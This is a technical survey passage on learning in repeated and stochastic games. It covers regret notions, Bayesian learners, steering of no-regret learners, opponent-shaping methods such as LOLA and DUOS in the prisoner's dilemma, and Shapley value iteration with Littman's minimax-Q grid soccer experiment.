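Another method minimises a simpler quantity, local RP-Regret, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time while keeping the others fixed. This makes the problem linear, so the learner can improve its strategy by small gradient steps. With two players, the guarantee requires ρ to be at most 1/8, which means the opponent's probability of cooperating can vary by at most 1/15 between any two histories. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates loses at least 1 point now and could gain at most 4/15 of a point in the next round, with smaller effects later. Opponents covered by the guarantee therefore react too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile.

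The remaining method treats the last M rounds as the state of a stochastic game. The learner adjusts how often each combination of state and actions occurs rather than adjusting the strategy directly, and this makes a non-convex problem convex. The method minimises RP-Regret itself, provided that the opponents change their strategies slowly. Its memory condition is also weaker, since players may react to the last M rounds in any way as long as every action keeps some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player who occasionally makes a random mistake satisfies this condition. If mistakes are rare, the best reply to such a player is to cooperate nearly always, which makes this the clearest case in which the theory leads a learner to cooperate.

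Both practical methods need the opponents' full strategies, meaning the probabilities of their actions after every history, and not just the moves they made. The number of histories grows exponentially with M. Liu and colleagues note that the impossibility results of Schlag and Zapechelnyuk and of Loftin and Oliehoek concern learners who cannot see the full strategies.

#### Equilibria and the stag hunt

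Suppose all players achieve low RP-Regret over a block of T₀ rounds, under the minimum-probability condition. If they then repeat the same sequence of strategies forever, the result is approximately a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in the sense that no player can gain much from a deviation that changes slowly over time. Low local RP-Regret gives an approximate equilibrium against all deviations, but only if it holds against alternatives with no limit on how much they change. The gradient method does not guarantee this.

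Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds an approximate subgame-perfect coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random device coordinates the players and no player gains much by ignoring it. The error shrinks as T₀^(−2/7), where T₀ is the number of iterations, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many iterations.

Players can have zero RP-Regret and still be in a bad equilibrium. Two players who always defect are an example, since neither can do better against the other's strategy. To see which equilibrium learners reach, Liu and colleagues ran the gradient method on a stag hunt. Two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0.5 each. If the players choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. They ran the method 10,000 times from random starting strategies, for 100,000 iterations each, with memories of one, two and three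 rounds. They report that minimising local RP-Regret led the players to the better equilibrium more often.

The result is encouraging, because simple learners that start at random tend to drift towards hare in this game, as in the earlier stag hunt. But it is an easier test than the prisoner's dilemma, because two stag hunters have no reason to deviate even in a single round, so they don't need a threat of punishment to keep hunting stag.

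### Learners with beliefs

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, updates these probabilities after every round by Bayes' rule, and always plays the strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because in calculating that payoff it weighs the value of what a risky move would reveal against the damage the move could do.

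A learner with γ = 0.9 believes its opponent is grim trigger with probability w and an unconditional cooperator otherwise. Cooperating forever has a normalised payoff of 3 against either opponent. Defecting forever yields 5 against the cooperator and 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4 against grim trigger, so its expected payoff is 5 − 3.6w. Defecting is therefore better only if w is below 5/9. A learner with w = 0.6 cooperates forever. Both opponents would respond by cooperating in every round, so w never changes and the learner never finds out which one it faces.

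Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such learners nevertheless come close to equilibrium. They assumed that each player maximises expected discounted payoff and initially gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. The players' forecasts then become accurate along the path of play. Because each player is playing a best reply to these forecasts, their play eventually becomes nearly indistinguishable from that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

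The theorem concerns the moves players actually make, and they may remain wrong about what would happen if they moved differently. Suppose two players always cooperate because each believes that the other uses grim trigger. Both are wrong, and either could get 5 per round by defecting. Yet they make the same moves as two grim-trigger players, who are in equilibrium.

When both players are Bayesian learners, the condition on beliefs becomes circular. Each player must give weight to the other's learning strategy, which depends on the other's beliefs, which must in turn give weight to the first player's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek describe this circular dependence as difficult to satisfy. Suppose both players expect one of the four opponents in the table at the start of this section. A player with these beliefs might do best to defect once as a test and then adjust, but that is not one of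 the four strategies, so the other player has given it no weight. Adding it to the other player's list may change that player's best reply, which then has to be added to the first player's list.

In 1997 John Nachbar proved that this difficulty arises in a large class of repeated games. If the players' beliefs cover a reasonably varied set of strategies in an even-handed way, the best replies to those beliefs fall outside the set, so the players cannot both optimise and learn to predict each other. Players can still meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, as two players easily do if both expect grim trigger and both use it, but these two have in effect agreed on an equilibrium before the game begins. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem shows how beliefs that already fit together lead to equilibrium, but not how players would come to hold such beliefs.

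### Steering a no-regret learner

An opponent that knows how the learner learns may take advantage of it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call this opponent the optimizer. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could get in a single round by publicly committing to a mixture of actions and letting the learner choose a best reply. They show that an optimizer can earn arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no redundant actions. The optimizer only needs to keep playing a mixture close to the one it would have committed to and wait for the learner to find the best reply.

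Against some learners, the optimizer can do even better. The following game is based on an example by Deng and colleagues, with the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, the optimizer gets at most 0 when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

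Now suppose that the learner always plays the action that would have earned most so far, and that the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner's scores develop like this:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until about round 550 and Right from then on, except in the first round, when all scores are equal. The optimizer gets 0 while the learner plays Left and 2 per round after that, for a total of about 900. Middle is the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half, but its low score from the first half keeps the learner from playing it before the game ends. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every "mean-based" learner, one that rarely plays an action whose past score is well below another's.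 Multiplicative weights and many other popular methods are mean-based.

The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single action would have earned more, so its external regret is about zero. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 450. Swap regret includes this loss. For each action, it compares what the learner earned in the rounds when it played that action with what the best replacement would have earned in those rounds, then adds up the differences. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an optimizer cannot get more than the Stackelberg value per round from a learner whose swap regret vanishes. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour had already shown in 2005 how to convert any no-regret method into one whose swap regret vanishes.

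Steering of this kind also fails in zero-sum games. It fails when the learner has only two actions as well, because low external regret then implies low swap regret. The prisoner's dilemma has two actions, so an optimizer can get no more than 1 per round against a no-regret learner. The learner is safe from manipulation, but it also defects against tit-for-tat and gets 1 per round when it could have gotten 3. Low swap regret does not correct this, because swap regret also treats the opponent's recorded moves as fixed.

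Finding the best plan against a learner can be much harder than finding a profitable one. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner. This holds even if the optimizer knows the learning rule exactly and may randomise in every round. In zero-sum games the task is easy, but the optimizer has little to gain, because the learner's regret limits how far the optimizer's payoff can rise above the value of the game. The hardness result gives learners limited protection, because it concerns worst-case games and near-optimal plans. In the example above, a single switch halfway through was enough to profit.

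### Learners that resist steering

Later work has tested how far low swap regret protects learners. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) confirms the basic result but notes that the optimizer's advantage may disappear very slowly. Learners must meet stronger conditions when players have private information or each round has several moves. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives one such condition, low profile swap regret, for a broad class of games and proves that an optimizer cannot manipulate learners who meet it.

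There is a simpler remedy in auctions. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) shows that any no-regret bidder becomes robust to manipulation by the auctioneer if it learns how to bid at each quantile of its range of valuations, instead of at each valuation. This holds for single-item auctions, even if the auctioneer changes the format over time, as long as higher bids never reduce the chance of winning and bidders can decline to take part. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), a learner with a spending limit can no longer guarantee low regret, so the paper instead studies how to design learners that resist manipulation and do well during any period when the opponent's behaviour is stable.

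An optimizer facing several learners can get less than the Stackelberg value, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners. The learners can also be manipulated. According to *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), low swap regret for each learner separately no longer prevents this, because independent learners cannot coordinate their random choices. The paper constructs learning rules that protect the group when every learner uses them, but it also proves that no such rules can run efficiently in general unless finding a Nash equilibrium is much easier than computer scientists believe.

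Resisting manipulation can also leave the learner worse off. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points to games where both sides earn more if the learner uses a rule that the optimizer can manipulate, including some in which one party offers the other a contract. An optimizer that can predict the learner's responses may be able to steer it to an outcome both prefer, and the learner loses that opportunity if its rule gives the optimizer no reason to steer it.

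## Gradient learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The no-regret learners of the previous section choose single actions, and in the prisoner's dilemma they end up defecting. A learner can instead adjust a whole strategy for the repeated game, and so may learn to reciprocate. Researchers mostly test this on memory-one strategies, because five numbers describe such a strategy and a formula gives the exact payoff of any pair of them. The learner adjusts its five numbers by gradient ascent. It calculates how its payoff would change if it raised each number slightly, then moves all five a small step in the direction that raises the payoff fastest.

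### The payoff of two memory-one strategies

The five numbers are the probabilities of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. When players X and Y both use such strategies, X's discounted sum of payoffs is

V = p₀ᵀ(I − γM)⁻¹r.

- p₀ lists the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round.
- M is a four-by-four table. Each row stands for the outcome of one round and gives the probabilities of the four outcomes in the next.
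- r lists X's payoffs for the four outcomes, here 3, 0, 5 and 1.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The outcome probabilities in round t are p₀ᵀMᵗ, so the discounted sum is p₀ᵀ(I + γM + γ²M² + …)r. The series in brackets adds up to (I − γM)⁻¹, just as 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1−γ).

Suppose X plays tit-for-tat, Y chooses its move by a coin toss in every round, and γ = 0.96. The first round ends in CC or CD with probability 1/2 each, and M is as follows.

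| Outcome now | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Multiplying p₀ᵀ by the inverse gives 6.5, 6.5, 6 and 6, the expected discounted number of rounds that end in each outcome. They sum to 25, which is 1/(1−γ). X's payoff is 6.5 × 3 + 6.5 × 0 + 6 × 5 + 6 × 1 = 55.5, or 2.22 per round after dividing by 25. The formula is smooth in all ten probabilities, so a computer can differentiate it exactly.

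### Why two naive learners usually defect

A naive learner climbs the gradient of its own payoff and treats the opponent's strategy as fixed. Suppose both players initially cooperate with probability 1/2 in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Against such an opponent, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, and neither move affects what the opponent does next. With a discount factor of γ = 0.96, the gradient is −1.5 for each player's opening probability and −9 for each of the other four, so both players become less likely to cooperate in the opening round and after every outcome.

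All four of those components are equal. The gradient pushes the learner away from cooperation as strongly after CC as after DD, so this first step does not move it towards reciprocity. Reciprocity would benefit the learner by giving the opponent a reason to change strategy, but the naive calculation does not account for that change.

Against tit-for-tat, the same coin-tosser's gradient would point toward cooperation instead. An extra cooperative move loses 1 or 2 points now but gains 3.5 × 0.96 = 3.36 points in the next round. Mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium at this γ, so two learners already playing it would have no reason to change, but they rarely reach it from a random start.

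Wolfe and Plotkin give an exact condition for a simplified dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Their players react only to the opponent's last move and care about average payoffs. Define the opponent's reciprocity as its probability of cooperating after the player cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the player defects. The player's gradient points towards more cooperation only if this reciprocity exceeds c/b. If c is half of b and the probabilities are random, the condition holds for a given player one time in eight and for both players one time in 64.

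### Anticipating the opponent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner that takes its influence on the opponent's learning into account. The method is known as LOLA. Write θ¹ and θ² for the two players' parameters and V¹ and V² for their payoffs. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step, Δθ² = η∇₂V², where η is the opponent's step size and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ². It then tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), the payoff after that step. With a linear approximation, the update is

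θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V².

The term δ∇₁V¹ is the naive learner's step, with step size δ. In the last term, the factor ∇₂V¹ measures how much the player would gain from each possible change in the opponent's parameters. The other factor, ∇₁∇₂V², measures how the player's parameters alter the opponent's gradient, and so its next step. Together they favour changes to the player's parameters that lead the opponent, following its own gradient, to update in ways that help the player.

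For the coin-tossers, if the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the extra term is about +727η for cooperating after the opponent has cooperated and about −979η for cooperating after the opponent has defected. With η = 0.02, the total gradient becomes +5.5 in the first case and −28.6 in the second. The player starts to reward cooperation and punish defection, although it aims only to raise its own payoff.

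Foerster and colleagues tested the method with γ = 0.96 and payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Tit-for-tat supports cooperation in this game whenever γ is at least 1/2. They trained 50 pairs of each kind, first with exact gradients and then with gradients estimated from sampled play.

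| Pair | Tit-for-tat-like play | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The payoffs are safer to rely on. If a fifth of the naive pairs had really cooperated, their average payoff would have been about −1.8. It was −1.98, which indicates almost complete defection.

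LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, a stochastic game in which two agents, one red and one blue, move about a grid and collect coins of either colour. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### Three faults and their remedies

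LOLA requires the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues removed the need for the true parameters by fitting a model of the opponent to its observed moves. The share of own-colour coins in the Coin Game then fell to around 60%, so access to the true parameters accounted for much of the benefit.

The second fault appears when both players use the method. Each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" and illustrate it with two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem. The riders push with forces x and y, and their losses are (x+y)² − 2x and (x+y)² − 2y. Naive learners settle at x + y = 1, where each has a loss of 0 if they push equally. LOLA riders each push harder because they expect the other to give way. With a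 step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, where each has a loss of 0.44 if they push equally.

Letcher and colleagues traced the problem to the part of the update that accounts for a player's influence on the opponent's step. LookAhead, a variant without that part, still predicts the opponent's step but takes it as given. It settles reliably at stable points but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so prediction alone is not enough for cooperation. Their method, SOS, uses the full LOLA update when it agrees with LookAhead's direction and shrinks the influence term when the two conflict or when play is close to a resting point. SOS kept LOLA's tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and did better on the tandem game. *COLA* (2022) addresses the false assumption by searching for a pair of update rules that correctly predict each other.

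The third fault is that the update depends on which parameters describe the strategy. Suppose the coin-tossers' parameters are the log-odds of cooperating, as is common in practice, instead of the probabilities. The strategies are the same, but with η = 0.02 the gradient for cooperating after cooperation is now about −2.25 + 0.23, and the player learns to defect. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses this problem by limiting how much each step changes the player's behaviour, whatever the parameters.

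### Learning as a game over episodes

LOLA accounts for only one update by the opponent, who may make thousands. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues proposed M-FOS, a method that treats the entire learning process as a larger game. Each round of this game is a whole episode of the original one. The state is the pair of current strategies (θ¹ₖ, θ²ₖ), the player's action is to choose θ¹ₖ₊₁, and the payoff is V¹(θ¹ₖ, θ²ₖ). The player maximises the sum of these payoffs over all episodes. If the opponent's learning rule is fixed, it is part of the transition function, and the player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The player can then find out how the opponent learns by trial and error, and no longer has to differentiate through the opponent's update.

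*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes M-FOS as having an inner agent that plays the game and an outer agent that adjusts the inner one. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents SHAPER, which merges the two into one recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found an error in how M-FOS assigns credit. Real learners update from a batch of games. In one of their experiments, the naive opponent played 16 games of ten rounds in parallel, updated its strategy, and repeated this over 20 episodes. A move in one game has only about a sixteenth of the influence on the update, but the updated opponent then plays all 16 games. The correct gradient must therefore divide the payoffs from the current episode by 16 relative to the later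 ones. M-FOS leaves out that factor, so immediate gains outweigh the effect on the opponent's learning. The corrected method, COALA-PG, led to cooperation, while the same network trained with the M-FOS rule ended in defection. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation from M-FOS, but with exact payoffs and strategies defined by five numbers, so the error matters mainly when agents learn from samples.

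Meulemans and colleagues also used the closed-form payoff to work out why such learners cooperate at all.

- A shaper trained against naive learners learns to extort them. Its strategies closely resemble the zero-determinant extortion strategies described earlier.
- If two of these extortioners then train against each other, each one's pressure makes the other more cooperative, and they end up cooperating.
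- In a mixed group of shapers and naive learners, both pressures operate together and the shapers learn to cooperate with one another. In a group consisting only of shapers, everyone defects, because no one gets to see how an opponent's learning responds.

This also explains why LOLA can do worse when it looks further ahead. In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, pairs of LOLA players cooperated when each looked ahead a few steps of naive learning by its opponent, but did badly when each looked ahead 20. After a few steps, the imagined opponent is still close to the real one, which is itself a shaper. After 20 steps, the imagined opponent has become easy to exploit, so each player tries to extort the other.

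Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues published in 2025, reaches a similar end without simulating the opponent's learning. Reinforcement learners commonly use an "advantage", A(t), which measures how much better the actions in round t turned out than the player's average prospects at that point. For two players i and j, the method replaces player i's advantage with

Aᵢ(t) + βγ · [γAᵢ(t−1) + γ²Aᵢ(t−2) + …] · Aⱼ(t),

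where β sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket is positive if recent rounds have gone well for i, and the formula then rewards i for actions that benefit j. If recent rounds have gone badly, it rewards actions that hurt j. The result is a graded form of tit-for-tat. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method scales to more than two agents, continuous actions and partial observation. *LOQA* (2024) likewise relies on estimates of what each action is worth to the opponent.

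### Cooperation without explicit shaping

In two studies from 2026, learners cooperated without a shaping term. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks by ordinary reinforcement learning in games of 100 rounds. Each network played half of its games against another learner and half against a memory-one strategy with five random probabilities, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The learners came to cooperate with one another, but they defected if the researchers either removed the random strategies or told each network whom it was playing.

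Weis and colleagues explain this by testing the stages separately. A network trained only on random strategies learns to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt within a single game, without changing its parameters. A second network trained against a frozen copy of the first learns to extort it by exploiting its adaptation. Two such extortioners then push each other towards cooperation. Each network acts as a naive learner within a game and as a shaper across games. A label identifying the opponent would remove the need to adapt. With one of the two training methods, however, some pairs of extortioners later fell back into defection.

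In October 2026, Wolfe and Plotkin used naive gradient learners and changed only the population. They simulated 2,500 players with random reactive strategies, each climbing the gradient of its average payoff against everyone, with c equal to half b. When all players had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, with players forgiving about half of all defections.

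At first all players become less forgiving, and the fast learners also become less willing to return cooperation. Once most players defect, there is little cooperation to return, so the gradient barely changes how a player would respond to it. Slow learners reach this stage still largely willing to return cooperation. If there are enough of them, reciprocity becomes advantageous again and the other players start to reciprocate too. Forgiveness then rises until reciprocity has fallen to c/b, where the gradient is zero.

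The cooperative state recovered from disturbances in all 500 simulations with varied learning rates, and in none of the 500 with a uniform rate. Small random errors in the updates also let a population with uniform rates recover, but an isolated pair of learners with such errors still ended in defection. The result therefore does not carry over to two programs that play only each other. It also assumes that every player knows its exact gradient against the whole population.

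### A learned update rule

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find the update rule instead of deriving one. In their method, DUOS, a small network takes a player's own record as input after each 20-round match and changes that player's probabilities of cooperating. The researchers trained this network to maximise the player's total payoff over many matches, then froze it. During play, it uses only the observed moves and the player's own payoffs.

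With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament of nine learning methods, although it lost six of its eight pairings. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments in the same way. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% towards the end. This is weaker evidence of cooperation between selfish learners than it appears, because when copies met during training, Lee and colleagues rewarded each with the average of both payoffs, so each copy's reward depended directly on the other's payoff.

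In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to plain reinforcement learning and did no shaping. The comparison also has a gap, because Advantage Alignment and LOQA failed Lee and colleagues' reproduction checks and did not take part. The methods in this section differ widely in what they need to know while they learn:

| Method | Information about the opponent |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Its strategy, or a model fitted to its moves, plus its payoffs and learning rule |
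| M-FOS in matrix games | Its current strategy |
| Advantage Alignment, LOQA | Estimates of what actions are worth to it |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG, DUOS | Its observed moves |

### Extortion

The ability that leads two shapers to cooperate also lets a shaper exploit a naive learner. Against DUOS, a naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. At those rates DUOS earns about 4.4 points per round and the naive learner about 0.6, less than the 1 point it could guarantee itself by always defecting. This happened even though the naive learner knew DUOS's current strategy exactly. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its cooperation therefore depends on how DUOS changes its strategy over time.

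Shaping can leave the other learner better off too. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a naive learner averaged −1.54 against LOLA and −1.99 against another naive learner. LOLA gained more, averaging −1.28. Meulemans and colleagues report a similar result in a game where two agents must clean a river before apples will grow. COALA-PG agents left most of the cleaning to naive partners, but those partners still earned more than naive learners paired with agents trained by the rival methods.

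How well two shapers do against each other depends heavily on the opponents they trained with. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, and its score against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma was close to the lowest of any method. A version of M-FOS that had also trained against other learners did slightly better against its copy than DUOS did. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, M-FOS and SHAPER both drove straight on, and so did DUOS when it met them, so they mostly crashed and scored 0 points each. An agent rewarded only for what it extracts from simple learners is therefore likely to do badly against another agent of the same kind.

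Naive gradient learners over memory-one strategies can discover that cooperating raises their payoff against a partner who reciprocates, and extortioners exploit this responsiveness. A learner could protect itself by becoming harder to influence, but it would then miss the gains from cooperating with a tit-for-tat player, as the no-regret learners of the previous section do.

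## Discounted stochastic games: Shapley's method and the grid soccer experiment

The learners in the last two sections met the same payoff table in every round. When actions also change the state, each player has to weigh an action's immediate payoff against the state it leads to. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, solved this problem for two players where player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game.

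### One table for each state

Suppose the players already knew v(s′), the discounted sum that player 1 can expect from each possible next state s′ when both play well. Their choice in the current state s would then be an ordinary one-round game. If player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, the entry in its table is

R(s, a, b) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) · v(s′),

which is the current payoff plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The value of such a table is the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee by randomising over the rows. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, player 2 can hold player 1 to exactly that amount by randomising over the columns. Linear programming finds both mixtures efficiently.

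The players do not know v in advance, but they can start from a guess and improve it:

1. Give every state a starting value, such as 0.
2. Fill in the table for each state, using the current values.
3. Solve each table and make the result the new value of that state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The rule that turns the old values into new ones is called the Shapley operator, and applying it repeatedly is called value iteration. If the starting values are all 0, the values after n updates are those of a game that ends after n rounds.

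Take a game with γ = 0.9 and a single state in which play can continue. If both players choose their first action, player 1 gets 1 and they play again. If both choose their second action, player 1 gets 1 and the game stops. If their choices differ, player 1 gets 0 and the game stops.

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first** | 1 + 0.9v | 0 |
| **Player 1: second** | 0 | 1 |

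Player 1 should choose the first action with the probability x that gives the same expected payoff against either column, so x(1 + 0.9v) = 1 − x. This gives x = 1/(2 + 0.9v) and a value of (1 + 0.9v)/(2 + 0.9v) for the table.

| Update | Value before | Probability of first action | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.395 | 0.605 |
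| 4 | 0.605 | 0.393 | 0.607 |

The value converges to about 0.607. Since the table is symmetric, both players use the first action with probability 0.393. In a one-round game, each would use it half the time.

Player 1 uses the first action less often, even though matching on it is worth more, because player 2 also knows that it is worth more. If player 1 used both actions equally, player 2 would always choose the second, and player 1 would get only 0.5. If player 2 used both equally, player 1 could always choose the first and get 0.909, because the game would continue half the time.

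### Why the updates settle

Suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most d in every state. The entries in the corresponding tables then differ by at most γd, because the current payoffs are the same and the next state's value is multiplied by γ. If player 1 uses the best mixture for one table in the other, the payoff it guarantees falls by at most γd. The same is true with the tables swapped, so the values of the two tables differ by at most γd.

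The Shapley operator is therefore a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. The change from one update to the next shrinks by at least that factor, so the values converge. The operator leaves only one set of values unchanged, because if there were two, an update would have to bring them closer together without changing either.

The final tables also provide the strategies. In each state, each player uses the best mixture for that state's table, regardless of how play got there. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) explains why this is optimal by imagining that the game stops after t rounds and player 1 then receives the value of the state reached. Working backward from the last round shows that player 1's stationary strategy guarantees at least v(s) in this shortened game, whatever player 2 does. The real game differs only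 after round t, where payoffs have a weight of at most γᵗ, so the difference vanishes as t grows. The strategy therefore guarantees player 1 at least v(s) in the real game too, even if player 2 uses the history of play.

In Shapley's original model, the game had a positive probability of stopping after each round, which has the same effect as discounting, so the model had no separate discount factor.

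At γ = 0.9, the contraction argument guarantees that each update removes at least a tenth of the error, so 66 updates reduce it at least a thousandfold. At γ = 0.99, the same guaranteed reduction takes 688 updates. The example converges much faster. Each update removes about 86% of the error because play continues only if both players choose the first action, which happens about 15% of the time.

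Value iteration can approximate the answer to any desired accuracy, but the exact answer may be irrational, as in the example, where it is (√4.81 − 1.1)/1.8. Hansen and Nie (2025) note in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* that researchers still do not know precisely how hard it is to compute optimal stationary strategies in these two-player zero-sum games. The difficult cases for approximation are those with γ very close to 1, where value iteration becomes slow.

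### Minimax-Q

Shapley's method requires the payoffs and transition probabilities. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, turned it into a method for learning from play. The learner, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) for each state s, each of its own actions a and each action o of the opponent. After receiving a payoff r and moving to state s′, it updates one entry:

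Q(s, a, o) ← (1−α) · Q(s, a, o) + α · [r + γV(s′)],

where α is the learning rate. It then solves the table for state s to get a new mixture of actions π and a new value:

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) · Q(s, a, o).

Ordinary Q-learning leaves out the opponent's action o and takes the highest estimate as the value of the state.

In the stopping game, an ordinary Q-learner facing an opponent who chooses at random learns values of 0.909 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so it always chooses the first. If the opponent then switches permanently to the second action, the Q-learner gets 0. Minimax-Q learns the four entries 1.547, 0, 0 and 1 and chooses the first action 39.3% of the time, which is worth 0.607 against any opponent. Minimax-Q must observe the opponent's actions, and it needs enough experience of every combination of actions.

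### Grid soccer

Littman tested both methods in a simplified soccer game on a grid of four rows and five columns. Two players occupy different squares, and one has the ball. In each step, both players choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the computer carries out the two moves in random order. If a player tries to enter the opponent's square, the move fails and the opponent gets the ball. Standing where the opponent wants to go is therefore a good way to defend.

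A player scores one point by carrying the ball into the correct goal. The players then return to their starting positions, and possession is assigned at random. The discount factor is 0.9, which makes it better to score early. There are 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 combinations of positions and possession. For each one, minimax-Q stores 25 estimates, while ordinary Q-learning stores five.

An attacker with a defender directly in front cannot rely on any fixed move, because a defender who knows the move can block it indefinitely. In one position Littman describes, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

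Littman trained four players for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. One player in each pair trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other trained against another learner using the same algorithm. All four chose a random action a fifth of the time to explore, and the learning rate α fell gradually from 1 to 0.01.

Littman then froze the four strategies and tested each for 100,000 steps against three opponents. The first moved at random. The second followed simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking, and had beaten the random player in 99.5% of games. The third was a new Q-learner trained to beat the frozen player it was facing. Each step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate the discount factor. The table gives the percentage of decided games that each player won, with the number of decided games in brackets.

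| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random | Minimax-Q, trained against itself | Q-learning, trained against random | Q-learning, trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% (6,500) | 99.3% (7,200) | 99.4% (11,300) | 99.5% (8,600) |
| Hand-built | 48.1% (4,300) | 53.7% (5,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 76.3% (3,300) |
| Trained challenger | 35.0% (4,300) | 37.5% (4,400) | 0.0% (5,500) | 0.0% (1,200) |

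The methods' win rates barely differ against the random opponent, although the Q-learner trained against that opponent won far more games in the same number of steps. Minimax-Q learns a policy for the worst possible opponent, so it doesn't take full advantage of a weak one.

The results against the hand-built player depended partly on luck. Littman found that the Q-learner trained against itself had a defence that happened to stop the hand-built player completely, while the other Q-learner had a strategy that happened to work badly against it. Slightly different rules for the hand-built player could have reversed the result.

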